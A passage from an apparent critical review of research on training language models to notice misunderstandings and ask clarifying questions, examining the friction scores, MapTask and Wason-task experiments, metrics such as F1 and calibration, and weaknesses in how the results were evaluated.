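They also searched for cases where one person silently switched to a different interpretation, with no check or clarification nearby, and found only 15. Silent switches may be rare, but they also leave almost nothing in a transcript for GPT-5 to detect, so the true number could be much higher.

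### Four beliefs for each reference

*Mind the Gap* adds second-order beliefs to this record. For each reference, Zhu and colleagues want to know which landmark the speaker means, which one the addressee settles on, which one the speaker thinks the addressee has in mind, and which one the addressee thinks the speaker means. Comparing the four answers gives five configurations. Here is each of them for the meadow, with the giver speaking:

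| Configuration | Giver means | Follower settles on | Giver thinks follower has in mind | Follower thinks giver means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | upper | upper | upper | upper |
| Silent divergence | lower | upper | lower | upper |
| Only the speaker has noticed | lower | upper | upper | upper |
| Only the addressee has noticed | lower | upper | lower | lower |
| Both have noticed | lower | upper | upper | lower |

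An addressee's own interpretation of a phrase is hard to separate from their belief about what the speaker meant, because people usually interpret a phrase by deciding what the speaker meant by it. The two can differ, for example, when the follower keeps working from the only meadow on their map but suspects that the giver has another one in mind.

The five configurations leave out people who agree but think they don't. Suppose both mean the upper meadow, but the follower worries that the giver means the lower one. The follower will probably ask an unnecessary question, which is the behaviour that training is supposed to discourage. The friction score doesn't count this as a conflict of belief, because it counts conflicts only where the two landmarks differ.

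GPT-5 infers the second-order beliefs from the dialogue, the maps, and labels that give each utterance's type, such as instruction or question. It also records how firmly the addressee responded, whether the response showed signs of trouble, such as a request for clarification, and whether the speaker was only asking if a landmark exists.

### From beliefs to a friction score

A fixed set of rules turns this record into F-, the measure of risk. Zhu and colleagues chose all the numbers by hand.

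| Component | Weight | What it measures in MapTask | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | How firmly the addressee responds | committed 0.05, no response 0.40, hesitant 0.55, withheld 0.70 |
| Contradiction | 0.20 | The strongest sign of trouble in the response | none 0, acknowledgment 0.05, pause 0.20, request for clarification 0.55, repair 0.65, contradiction 0.85 |
| Hazard | 0.30 | How the maps differ on this landmark | no difference 0, different names 0.30, duplicated 0.55, missing from one map 0.65 |
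| Value conflict | 0.35 | Whether beliefs diverge and who has noticed | no divergence 0, both noticed 0.25, one noticed 0.55, neither noticed 0.95 |

The rules multiply the hazard score by 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3, depending on how much of the task remains. The examples below use a multiplier of 1.0.

Suppose the giver means the lower meadow, the follower settles on the upper one and says "okay" with confidence, and neither suspects anything. Then

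F- = 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.515

If the follower gives the same confident "okay" about a landmark that is identical on both maps, and both people mean the same one, the last two terms vanish:

F- = 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0175

The two replies sound exactly alike, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the maps and the estimated beliefs, as the researchers intended.

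The components keep their names from Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's general formulas but measure different things. In the general version, uncertainty is the gap between confidence and the chance of being right, so a follower who is 95% sure and almost certainly wrong scores close to 0.95. In the MapTask version, the same follower scores 0.05 because they sound sure. Hazard is a property of the maps and has no connection to safety or policy, and value conflict takes one of four values instead of varying continuously.

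The general formula gives each candidate reply its own F-, so a reckless guess can score worse than a question. The MapTask version instead gives every reply in a given situation the same F-. That suits FTR, which needs a risk estimate for each context, but it means F- can't help choose between replies.

The hand-set numbers also give a higher score to a clarifying question than to silent divergence. Suppose the follower hesitantly settles on the upper meadow and rightly asks the giver which one they mean. One person has now noticed the problem, and all four components equal 0.55, so F- is 0.55, compared with 0.515 for silent divergence. A score designed to find the moments when a model should speak up ought to be higher when nobody has spoken, even if the disagreement still exists until the giver answers.

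F+, the expected benefit of an intervention, comes from a second table of hand-set numbers. It divides the situations more finely than the five configurations do:

| Situation | Verify | Clarify | Redirect | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent divergence | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Only the speaker has noticed | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Only the addressee has noticed | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
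| Open dispute | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Suspicious reference to a duplicated landmark | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Aligned | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Aligned after a repair | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Underspecified reference | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Question about whether a landmark exists | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

F+ ranks silent divergence first for verification, at 0.95. In the general framework, this number would be the expected fall in uncertainty after a particular intervention. But the table gives every question of the same type the same value, so the follower's unhelpful "a vast meadow?" gets the same value as a question that checks where the meadow is.

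*Mind the Gap* calls F+ productive and F- unproductive, as this account does, in its equations and throughout its text except for one sentence that swaps the names.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the exact weights. With four equal weights, misunderstood references still score higher than pending ones on average, although the gap shrinks from 0.218 to 0.179. Changing single weights by up to 20% alters the order of the configurations only slightly. Another check multiplies all the weights by the same factor, but this can't change any ordering, so it doesn't test whether the results depend on the weights.

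### How well the score tracks misunderstanding

The test set has 761 references from 24 conversations held out of training. Mean F- is 0.193 for the 692 pending references and 0.390 for the 69 misunderstood ones. The means in the training conversations are nearly the same, at 0.185 and 0.375.

The maps probably don't produce this gap on their own, although F- includes a score for map differences and misunderstandings cluster around duplicated landmarks. Across all pending and misunderstood references in the corpus, hazard with a multiplier of 1 adds about 0.13 to the average pending reference and 0.16 to the average misunderstood one. That explains only 0.03 of a gap of about 0.20. Most of the rest must come from the estimated beliefs and the addressee's response.

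But this compares two kinds of reference that Zhu and colleagues treat as frictive. The 692 and the 69 add up to the full 761, so the comparison includes no references that Li and colleagues labelled as aligned. Those make up 72% of the corpus, and they are where it matters most that a model stays silent.

The researchers also report recall, the share of misunderstandings that the method detects. It detects 45 of the 69 in the test set, or 65.2%. They do not report its false-alarm rate, which makes the recall hard to interpret, because a method that flagged every reference would have a recall of 100%. The method may flag quite a lot of references. For the training experiments, the researchers filtered the test set down to 278 references and classed 120 as divergent. At most 69 of the 120 can be misunderstandings, so at least 51 are references that Li and colleagues had labelled as pending.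 Some of these may be real divergences, but nobody has checked how many.

A much simpler rule, flagging every reference to a duplicated landmark, would catch 115 of the 239 misunderstandings in the whole corpus (48%) while flagging 7% of all references. This rule needs both maps but no estimate of anyone's beliefs. The belief-based method has higher recall, but its advantage may be smaller than the 65.2% figure makes it seem at first.

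The method already includes a rule of this kind, a fallback that uses the fact that the landmark is duplicated when the beliefs are uninformative. The fallback accounts for 18 of the 45 detections. The other 27 come from configurations that involve second-order beliefs, and when Zhu and colleagues remove those configurations, recall falls from 65.2% to 26.1%. They conclude that the signal depends materially on second-order beliefs.

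This does not follow, because the speaker and the addressee have different landmarks in mind in every one of those configurations. A method that compared only these two first-order beliefs would catch all 27 cases without knowing what either person thinks the other believes. The drop in recall reflects how the researchers sorted the detections and does not show what information the detections required. Second-order beliefs add information about whether anyone has noticed the divergence, which recall does not measure. A fairer test would change the information used in training and check whether the trained model behaves differently, and the researchers do run a version of that test.

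The accuracy of the estimated beliefs is also in doubt. On the test set, GPT-5's account of which landmark the speaker meant matches the labels from Li and colleagues 64.1% of the time, and its account of the addressee's landmark matches 80.6% of the time. These figures are puzzling because *Mind the Gap* also describes the first-order beliefs as coming directly from those labels. If they did, comparing the speaker's and addressee's beliefs would find every misunderstanding, since Li and colleagues define misunderstandings by that comparison. The recall was 65.2%, which suggests that the method used GPT-5's own new estimates. Because GPT-5 also produced the original labels, the 64.1% mostly shows how often it agrees with itself under different instructions, and it could be wrong both times.

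Second-order beliefs have no correct answers to compare with, so one of the researchers labelled 60 references by hand without seeing GPT-5's output. The researcher agreed with GPT-5 on 82% of the speaker's second-order beliefs (κ = 0.80) and 80% of the addressee's (κ = 0.77). This is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-5's inferences are reasonable, but it comes from one session of about two hours by one person who already knew the scheme. With 60 items, the true rate behind the observed 82% could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. It is also unknown how often two independent people would agree, which is the usual test of whether a question like this has a stable answer.

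Agreement between an annotator and a language model may also be easier to reach than it appears. When people believe they understand each other, each assumes the other believes what they do. An annotator and a model could both apply that rule and agree on most such cases without understanding the conversation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out reliance on correlated cues in the language and interaction. For example, GPT-5 might have learned that a quick "okay" after a duplicated landmark tends to mean a misunderstanding. A signal based on such cues could still be useful in training, but it might fail in a task where misunderstandings have different causes.

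### Hindsight and the view from both maps

GPT-5 had two advantages over anyone taking part in these conversations. It could use what people said later, and it could see both maps.

Hindsight seems to matter a lot for estimating beliefs from recorded dialogue. Zhu and colleagues first tried to predict beliefs from the dialogue immediately around each reference, but the predictions were worse than always giving the same answer. The divergence often became clear only after a later repair, contradiction or failure, so they let GPT-5 use later turns to reconstruct what people had believed earlier. That is a reasonable way to produce training data, but it doesn't show that a model could make the same estimate during a live conversation, when it would have to decide whether to speak.

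Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) measured both advantages on the same corpus in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, whether the two participants shared an interpretation of each reference. Their main score is macro-F1, which balances performance on aligned and non-aligned cases. With both maps and the dialogue up to the reference, the model scored 0.630. Adding the rest of the exchange about that stretch of the route raised this to 0.671. Without maps, the same addition raised the score from 0.532 to 0.591. These gains are much smaller than the failed first attempt in *Mind the Gap* would suggest.

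When the model had the later dialogue, adding both maps improved its overall score but reduced the share of non-aligned references it caught from 67.7% to 51.8%. The model tended to treat a landmark that both people could see as one they had agreed on. Written descriptions of the maps had the same effect and blank images did not, so the effect came from the maps' content. The bias varied across the five small models in the study and may be weaker in larger ones. But GPT-5 also had both maps when it labeled this corpus. If it shares the bias, it labeled some silent divergences as aligned, and they are missing from the count.

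One response is to give the model only one participant's view. Zhu and colleagues argue for this in their paper on perceptual asymmetry, which applies FPO to people who see different things rather than people who see the same thing and disagree about it. They tested GPT-5, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-4-Scout on 200 references. All three had F1 scores 0.47 to 0.69 higher with only the giver's map than with both maps. F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of flagged cases that were correct.

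However, the question changed along with the maps. With only the giver's map, the models had to say whether the phrase was ambiguous on that map, instead of comparing the two people's interpretations. The correct answer was yes whenever the landmark appeared twice. All 100 difficult references were to duplicated landmarks and all 100 easy ones were to identical landmarks, so a model could get every item right by counting how many times the landmark appeared. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* kept the question the same, and its models did no better overall with the giver's map alone than with both maps (0.669 against 0.671) and caught fewer of the non-aligned cases (43.6% against 51.8%). The large advantage of the giver's map alone in the perceptual asymmetry paper therefore probably comes from the easier question.

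A second experiment in that paper avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues had a model identify the landmark a phrase refers to on the giver's map, do the same separately for the follower's map, and flag the phrase if the answers differed. The 200 references included 13 misunderstandings that the participants later repaired. Gemma-4-31B flagged all 13 when it read the maps separately, but only 5 when it saw them together. GPT-5 flagged all 13 with separate readings and 12 with both maps together.

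That is a big improvement for Gemma, and the method is attractive because it makes comparing perspectives part of the procedure instead of hoping that the model will do it. But the score again leaves out false alarms. It is the number of repaired misunderstandings that the model flagged, divided by the 43 misunderstandings in the sample, so a model that flagged all 200 references would also have scored a perfect 13.

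## Training experiments on recorded human dialogue

A model that can flag misunderstandings in a transcript may still be no better at conversation. The first attempts to connect these two skills used recorded dialogue, which is cheap to obtain and shows how people talk, but the people in a recording can't reply to what the model says.

### The dispute over MindCraft

In the MINDCRAFT games of 2021, two players each had different parts of a recipe and had to build a material together. For *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023) recorded 60 more games, bringing the total to 160. They tested whether estimates of a partner's mind help a model work out what each player still needs to learn.

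The full recipe is a set of links between materials, such as which two blocks combine to make a third. Both players know all the materials, but each sees only some of the links. The model follows the game from one player's perspective and predicts which links that player is missing and which of that player's links the partner is missing.

The model first learned to predict dialogue moves, such as a request or a statement about a material, which seven annotators had labelled by hand (κ = 0.81). It then learned to predict what the partner was working on, what they thought was finished, and what they knew how to make. Finally, the researchers froze these predictors and gave their internal features to a third model, which predicted the missing links. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

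| Features added | Partner's missing links | Own missing links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 17.0 |
| Partner's knowledge | 74.4 | 19.0 |
| Partner's intention | 74.5 | 21.0 |
| Intention and dialogue moves | 75.0 | 19.8 |
| All of the above, plus what the partner thinks is finished | 73.5 | 17.4 |

The features helped by a few points and made the predictions steadier as a game went on. It is unclear whether they helped because they described the partner's mind. The best intention predictor scored only 14.9, compared with 46.0 for human players, yet intention features gave some of the largest gains. Adding every kind of feature helped less than adding intention alone, although overfitting could explain that, since there were only 160 games.

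In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) challenged the result. They represented the plans as graphs and built the task's constraints into the model. These changes nearly doubled performance at predicting a player's own missing links, and the benefit of the theory-of-mind features shrank. They concluded that the features more likely reflected patterns in the data with no visible link to theory of mind.

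A gain over a weak baseline is poor evidence that belief estimates matter, because a stronger baseline may do as well without them. The same problem applies to the MapTask experiment, where the model has to choose a reply as well as predict what people know.

### What the MapTask model sees

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. They used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

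Each example consists of a reference to a landmark and the addressee's next reply. The researchers removed questions about whether a landmark exists, as well as references too vague to compare. That left 663 training examples, 216 with divergent beliefs and 447 with aligned ones. The test set has 278 examples from other conversations. According to the estimated beliefs, 120 of these warrant an intervention and 158 do not.

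The model takes the addressee's place and receives a short summary of the addressee's beliefs, followed by the dialogue so far. In one test example, the summary says that the model interprets the partner's phrase as "the wheat fields (instance #1) on your map (upper)" and believes the partner meant the same place. Zhu and colleagues fill in the summary from the first-order labels and keep the second-order labels out of the prompt, although the statement about what the partner meant looks like a second-order belief.

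The model's input never includes the other person's map or beliefs, or the friction score, which are used only to shape training. This is sensible because a real participant wouldn't have that information either.

The belief summary is less realistic because it comes from annotations by GPT-5, which had both maps and could use later turns of the dialogue. A person knows which meadow they have in mind, but the language model didn't form the belief described in the summary. In a live conversation, a system would have to choose the landmark from the dialogue so far, and it would sometimes choose the wrong one.

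The summary may also strongly hint at when to ask. The words "instance" and "upper" suggest that the map has more than one set of wheat fields. It is fair to give this information to a player who can see both copies, but doing so brings the model close to the simple rule of asking about every duplicated landmark, which needs no theory of mind.

### Training on replies that people already gave

The FPO methods require a model to produce its own replies and receive scores for them. A recording contains only the reply that someone gave, so each method needed changes. The experiments omitted GRFR, which ranks several whole dialogues from the same starting point.

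The baseline is DPO, trained on pairs in which the preferred reply is a repair from the corpus wherever beliefs diverge. Friction therefore already influences the baseline through the choice of pairs.

#### FAR

FAR adds a friction term to the reward, weighted by estimated risk. The recorded reply is often the wrong one to reward, since a follower who has the wrong meadow in mind may just say "okay". Zhu and colleagues first tried giving such replies a negative reward, but training collapsed because the model had no better reply to learn from. They then replaced these replies with repairs from elsewhere in the corpus and gave each repair a task reward of 1.

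They trained on the result with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a text more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the running average. Suppose the average is 1.2. A repair with a reward of 1.5 gets a weight of 0.3, while an acknowledgment with a reward of 1.0 gets −0.2. Training would make the acknowledgment less likely, even though it was the right reply in its context.

REINFORCE normally trains a model on text it has just generated. Here people wrote all the text, so this version of FAR is closer to weighted imitation. The model can't find better questions than those in the corpus, or replies that raise the friction score without helping anyone. The experiment therefore can't show whether FAR resists that kind of gaming.

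#### FTR

FTR trains the model to reproduce a target reply while a KL penalty holds it near the base model. The weight on the penalty is

β = 1 / (1 + 3F-)

For the silent divergence about the meadow, F- was 0.515, so β is about 0.39. For the confident "okay" about a landmark that is identical on both maps, F- was 0.0175, so β is about 0.95. The penalty is therefore about 2.4 times heavier in the harmless case.

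The effect on learning is smaller than that ratio suggests. Let r be the trained model's probability for the target reply divided by the base model's probability for it. Zhu and colleagues estimate the KL penalty as r − 1 − log r, which is zero when r = 1. Learning the reply lowers the imitation loss by log r. For one example considered alone, with both terms measured over the whole reply, the best trade-off is

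r = 1 + 1/β = 2 + 3F-

So training would multiply the probability of the target reply by about 3.5 at the silent divergence and by about 2.1 in the harmless case. These figures are only rough guides because the examples share model weights, but they show that friction in FTR fairly gently adjusts how much the model learns from each example.

What the model learns still depends on the target reply. The researchers describe replacing mistaken acknowledgments only for FAR. If FTR's targets still include them, the lighter penalty helps the model learn the mistaken "okay" in the contexts where it does the most harm.

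#### FPP

FPP trains on pairs in which the preferred reply has the higher F+. The table of F+ values covers interventions but not ordinary answers, so the researchers defined the value of answering in an aligned context as 1 minus the highest F+ of any intervention. For a simple aligned reference, that gives 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so an ordinary answer is preferred to a needless check. They also weighted each pair by F- plus a small constant so that riskier contexts would count more.

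### Results over three training runs

Rules label each test reply as an intervention or not. The main score is F1, twice the number of correct interventions divided by the number made plus the number warranted. Zhu and colleagues trained DPO, FAR and FTR three times each from different random starting points.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.344 | 0.152 | 0.398 | 0.298 ± 0.106 |
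| FAR | 0.439 | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.411 ± 0.023 |
| FTR | 0.417 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.430 ± 0.009 |

FTR beat DPO in every run. FAR beat DPO in two runs and was slightly behind in the third. Much of the difference in the means comes from DPO's bad second run. Without that run, DPO's mean would be 0.371.

The paper's main comparison covers a single run and gives FAR an F1 of 0.416. The DPO and FTR scores match those in run 1 above, but FAR scored 0.439 in that run, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The reported FAR mean of 0.411 uses 0.439. Using 0.416 instead would lower the mean to about 0.403, which matters little for the ranking.

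The researchers emphasise that FAR and FTR are more stable than DPO. The results suggest this, but three runs are too few to estimate stability well. The researchers also tried different penalties and settings for FTR in pilot runs and describe no similar search for DPO, so some of DPO's trouble may come from poorly chosen settings.

Zhu and colleagues also report that all six same-run comparisons with DPO are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.003). The margins reported with these tests, from 13.3 to 42.5 percentage points, are the preferences of a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which judged pairs of replies, so the tests probably don't compare F1. In the third run, the judge favoured FAR by 42.5 points even though DPO had the higher F1. Zhu and colleagues say that the judge's preferences in the main comparison become inconclusive once they control for reply length, so these tests add little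 support.

### Calibration where the answer is always yes

The second main claim is that FAR and FTR are better calibrated than DPO in contexts that warrant an intervention. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers measure confidence as the probability of the reply's first token. This measure is rough because a model may give a high probability to acknowledging an instruction but split that probability between "okay" and "right".

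Expected calibration error (ECE) groups replies by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | ECE, intervention warranted | Brier score, intervention warranted | ECE, beliefs aligned | ECE, all test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.148 | 0.174 |
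| FAR | 0.227 | 0.281 | 0.208 | 0.152 |
| FTR | 0.178 | 0.293 | 0.220 | 0.189 |

The improvement in warranted contexts is large and holds over the three runs, with a mean ECE of 0.523 for DPO, 0.225 for FAR and 0.192 for FTR. But part of it may only reflect a greater willingness to intervene. Zhu and colleagues treat the Brier score as an independent check because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The score loses this property when intervening is the right answer in every test case, because a model can then score perfectly by always intervening with full confidence.

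FPP did this in the main comparison, scoring a perfect 0.000 on both measures in warranted contexts but the worst possible ECE, 1.000, in aligned ones. Over all test items, FTR was slightly worse calibrated than DPO, and FAR was slightly better. The untrained model, at 0.146, was better calibrated than all three.

### Why intervening every time scores highest

FPP also had the highest F1 in the main comparison, at 0.603. This score follows from arithmetic. A model that intervenes on all 278 test items gets all 120 warranted ones right, so its F1 is

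2 × 120 / (278 + 120) = 0.603

F1 is meant to balance missed interventions against needless ones, but interventions are warranted so often in this test set that indiscriminate asking scores higher than every other method in the experiment.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many interventions FAR and FTR made or what share of them were correct. Without those numbers, an F1 near 0.42 is hard to interpret. A model that intervened 33 times and was right 32 times would score 0.42, and its only serious fault would be the cases it missed. A model that intervened on 112 items chosen at random would be right about 48 times and score 0.41, despite having learned nothing about when to ask.

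The paper also cites InfoEff, an estimate of how efficient a model's interventions are, as evidence that the gains don't come from indiscriminate intervention. DPO scores 3.99, FAR 3.92 and FTR 3.94. But FPP intervenes in every exchange and still scores 3.78, only about 5% below DPO, so InfoEff can't rule out that indiscriminate intervention produces the gains.

### What went wrong with FPP

Zhu and colleagues blame FPP's collapse on its use of pairs, which rank replies without giving an absolute signal that intervention is unnecessary. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also learns from pairs and did not collapse.

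The weights are a more likely cause. Only the aligned pairs train the model to hold back, and FPP gives them very little weight. Ignoring the small constant, a pair with the same F- as the silent divergence (0.515) has about 29 times the weight of one with the same F- as the harmless "okay" (0.0175). If all the training examples resembled these two, the 216 divergent examples would have about 14 times the total weight of the 447 aligned ones.

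A change to the training targets may also have made this worse. The rules for detecting interventions matched only 9.3% of the corpus repairs used as targets, so for FPP the researchers added a marker to the start of the others, such as "sorry" for a clarification or "so" for a verification. A model could learn to start every reply with "so", and the rules would count each one as an intervention, whatever came next.

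The 9.3% figure also casts doubt on the scores of the other methods. The paper describes the markers only for FPP, so DPO and FAR apparently learned from repairs that the rules mostly miss. A model that learned to repair misunderstandings the way MapTask speakers do could therefore be scored as hardly ever intervening. DPO's F1 might be low partly because the rules miss the repairs it learned to make.

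The paper also reports contradictory results for FPP. In the main comparison, FPP intervenes on every item. In the results for the three separate runs, its F1 is 0.000 each time, which means that the rules found no correct interventions, and its ECE in warranted contexts is 0.512. The researchers say that the scores are identical across runs "by construction" but do not reconcile them with the 0.603. The two sets of results may treat the markers differently, or one may be a mistake, but FPP appears to fail in both.

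### How much the training adds

The most important control is the model before training. Given the same belief summary, it already scores 0.410, about the same as FAR and FTR in the main comparison. Zhu and colleagues also tested each model without the summary. The scores without it, shown below, are calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | F1 with belief summary | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
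| Untrained | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.344 | 0.330 |
| FAR | 0.416 | 0.343 |
| FTR | 0.417 | 0.349 |

With the summary, FTR scores 0.007 higher than the untrained model, or about one extra correct intervention on a test of this size. FTR's average over three runs is 0.430, a slightly larger lead. Without the summary, both FAR and FTR score slightly lower than the untrained model.

DPO made the model worse at this task, and FAR and FTR mostly avoided the damage. The researchers agree, writing that the two methods mainly preserve and condition an existing ability. This could help someone who has to fine-tune a model on dialogue for another reason and wants it to keep asking questions, but it is a much weaker result than showing that friction teaches a model when to ask.

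FAR and FTR lose about 0.07 when the summary is missing, which shows that they did not fully learn to infer the relevant beliefs. They still depend on the summary during the conversation, so a live system would need a good way to produce it. The untrained model loses 0.060, so training did not reduce this dependence.

Prompting scored higher than every training method except FPP, whose score means little. The researchers gave the untrained model five worked examples and tested two versions of the prompt. In the first, two examples had divergent beliefs and three had aligned ones, and the prompt included an instruction to ask a brief clarifying question if the reference was ambiguous. This version scored 0.490. The second version, which scored 0.510, used examples chosen without regard to beliefs and omitted the instruction.

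So the examples helped, but choosing them by friction did not. The examples may have taught the model what a MapTask reply sounds like, or made it more willing to intervene in general. Both versions add 2,000 to 3,000 tokens to the prompt, which training would avoid. But the untrained model with only the belief summary also avoids those extra tokens, and it roughly matches the trained models.

### Testing whether friction and second-order beliefs matter

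Two further controls are meant to isolate friction's contribution. The first is a version of DPO that ignores friction and prefers the reply recorded in the corpus over one taken from a different dialogue. Its F1 is 0.282, compared with 0.344 for standard DPO and about 0.416 for FAR and FTR. Zhu and colleagues take these differences as evidence that choosing pairs by friction helps, and that using the friction score directly helps further.

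Neither step isolates friction. In the friction-blind version, the model learns to tell a relevant reply from one that belongs to another conversation, rather than learning when to ask. The preferred reply may also be the mistaken "okay" that the method is supposed to correct. The result comes from a single run, and its score is well inside the range of 0.152 to 0.398 that standard DPO covered by chance.

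Moving from DPO to FAR or FTR changes the whole training objective as well as the use of friction. DPO compares two replies, while FTR imitates one reply under a KL penalty. None of the reported controls trains FTR with the same penalty in every context, which would be a simple way to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of friction. If a constant β of 0.7 also gave an F1 of 0.42, the friction score would have contributed nothing to that result.

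The second control tests the claim about theory of mind more directly. It removes the second-order configurations from the friction score and keeps the rest of the training the same.

| Method | F1 without second-order configurations | F1 with them | Brier score without them | Brier score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 0.368 | 0.416 | 0.253 | 0.281 |
| FTR | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.293 |

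F1 rises with second-order information, but the Brier scores, which cover only contexts that warrant an intervention, get slightly worse. The researchers reasonably describe this as an effect on intervention rather than a general improvement in calibration.

But the comparison uses a single run of each version. FTR's gain of 0.017 is smaller than the 0.021 difference between its best and worst runs, and FAR's gain of 0.048 is smaller than the 0.056 spread between its runs. Repeated runs of both versions could show a real effect, and FAR's gain is large enough to make that worth trying.

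The control also has the same flaw as the earlier test of recall, because removing these configurations probably removes most of the information about whether the landmarks differ, as well as who has noticed. The remaining first-order channel detected none of the misunderstandings in the test set and only 1.4% in the training set. A test of second-order beliefs alone would keep the information about whether the landmarks differ and remove only the information about who has noticed.

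### What counts as a correct intervention

The test labels and the training signal come from the same scheme of estimated beliefs. Zhu and colleagues note that their main results do not depend on a language model judging the replies, but those results do depend on GPT-5's judgment of which contexts warrant a reply. If GPT-5 tends to label a divergence wherever a landmark appears twice, a model can learn to do the same in training and be scored as correct on the test. Using different conversations for the test doesn't remove errors that GPT-5 makes in both sets.

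Most of the test conversations almost certainly use maps that also appear in training, because the researchers split the corpus by conversation and there are only 16 pairs of maps. A model could learn that "vast meadow" causes trouble without learning how to recognise trouble on an unfamiliar map.

Interventions are warranted in 43% of test items, far more often than they would be in an ordinary conversation. Misunderstandings make up only 1.8% of references in the whole corpus. A model that wrongly intervened on one in ten of the corpus's aligned references would ask over 900 needless questions, with only 239 misunderstandings to find. An F1 score on the filtered test set is therefore weak evidence of whether people would tolerate the model as a conversation partner.

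Finally, the experiment stops after one reply, so nobody answers the model's question or draws a route. Credit depends only on whether the model intervened, which means an unhelpful "a vast meadow?" can earn as much as a question that exposes the mistake.

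## Experiments with simulated groups

Language models can simulate the partners that recorded dialogue lacks, and a laboratory at Colorado State University has run a series of experiments that use them this way. Krishnaswamy, who co-proposed FPO, is an author of all of them.

### Training on a described disagreement

The first paper in the series, *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025), presents FAAF, a method for training a model to join a group discussion and prompt people to re-examine their assumptions. FAAF starts from a "frictive state", in which participants hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task. A sentence or two of ordinary language describes the disagreement. This description covers only first-order beliefs, and there is no friction score like the one for MapTask.

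One of their two tasks is the Wason card puzzle. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must choose the fewest they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Many people choose the 4 anyway. A description might be that the group is testing the rule in only one direction, and a good intervention would ask whether anything on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

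On paper, FAAF is a game between two policies. One writes the description φ, and the other writes the intervention f:

min over π_φ, max over π_f of the expected value of [P(f preferred to φ) − β × KL(π_f ‖ π₀) + β × KL(π_φ ‖ π₀)]

P is the probability that an expert would prefer the intervention to leaving the disagreement as it is, and π₀ is the reference model. Nath and colleagues say that the first policy searches for the most pressing points of tension. Read literally, though, the formula has this policy minimise P, so it favours disagreements that an expert would rather leave alone.

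This matters less than it might, because nobody plays the game in training. Nath and colleagues derive a supervised loss for a single model, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected intervention. Let A be the margin by which the model has come to favour the preferred one, compared with the reference model, when it can read φ. Let B be the same margin when it can't. Then

loss = (1 − β(A + B))²

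With β = 10, the loss is zero when the margins add up to 0.1. A total of 0.08 gives a loss of 0.04 and a total of 0.3 gives a loss of 4, so this loss also penalizes overshooting, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Neither A nor B includes the probability of the description itself, so the loss as printed mainly trains the model's response to a disagreement that something else has identified.

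It also doesn't teach the model when to speak, because both members of every pair are interventions. Nath and colleagues leave timing as an open problem. The belief estimate here controls what the model asks, a narrower role than it has in FPO.

### Who wrote the data, and who judged it

People rarely make interventions of this kind. DeliData, a collection of 500 group chats about the card puzzle, has an average of 3.46 per group, or about one utterance in ten. The Weights Task has only ten recordings, each showing three people weighing coloured blocks. Because examples were scarce, GPT-4o described the disagreements, wrote candidate interventions and scored them out of 10. This produced 68,618 training pairs for the card puzzle, many of them copies with different letters and numbers on the cards. For the Weights Task, GPT-4o generated whole conversations, which produced 56,698 pairs.

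Two people compared 50 pairs from each task. They agreed closely with each other on the card puzzle (κ = 0.92) and moderately on the Weights Task (κ = 0.58). Nath and colleagues treat this as evidence that GPT-4o's preferences match human ones, but agreement between two annotators doesn't by itself show that either agreed with GPT-4o.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with FAAF and three alternatives: DPO; Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss; and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that here relied on a learned reward model. GPT-4o then compared each model's interventions with those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

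| Method | Card puzzle | Weights Task, simulated | Weights Task, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| IPO | 70.1 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 70.8 | 82.9 | 89.0 |
| FAAF | 75.7 | 91.5 | 90.9 |

FAAF had the highest score in every comparison. On the recorded Weights Task, which has the messiest human speech, it led DPO by 1.9 points. Each score had a standard error of about 3 points, so that result is a tie.

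A second comparison tests more directly whether the belief description helps. Nath and colleagues trained one version of FAAF with only A, which uses the description, and another with only B, which doesn't. This time the judge was the reward model from the PPO training. The figures are again percentages of wins.

| Version | Card puzzle: vs DPO | vs IPO | vs PPO | Simulated weights: vs DPO | vs IPO | vs PPO |
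|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
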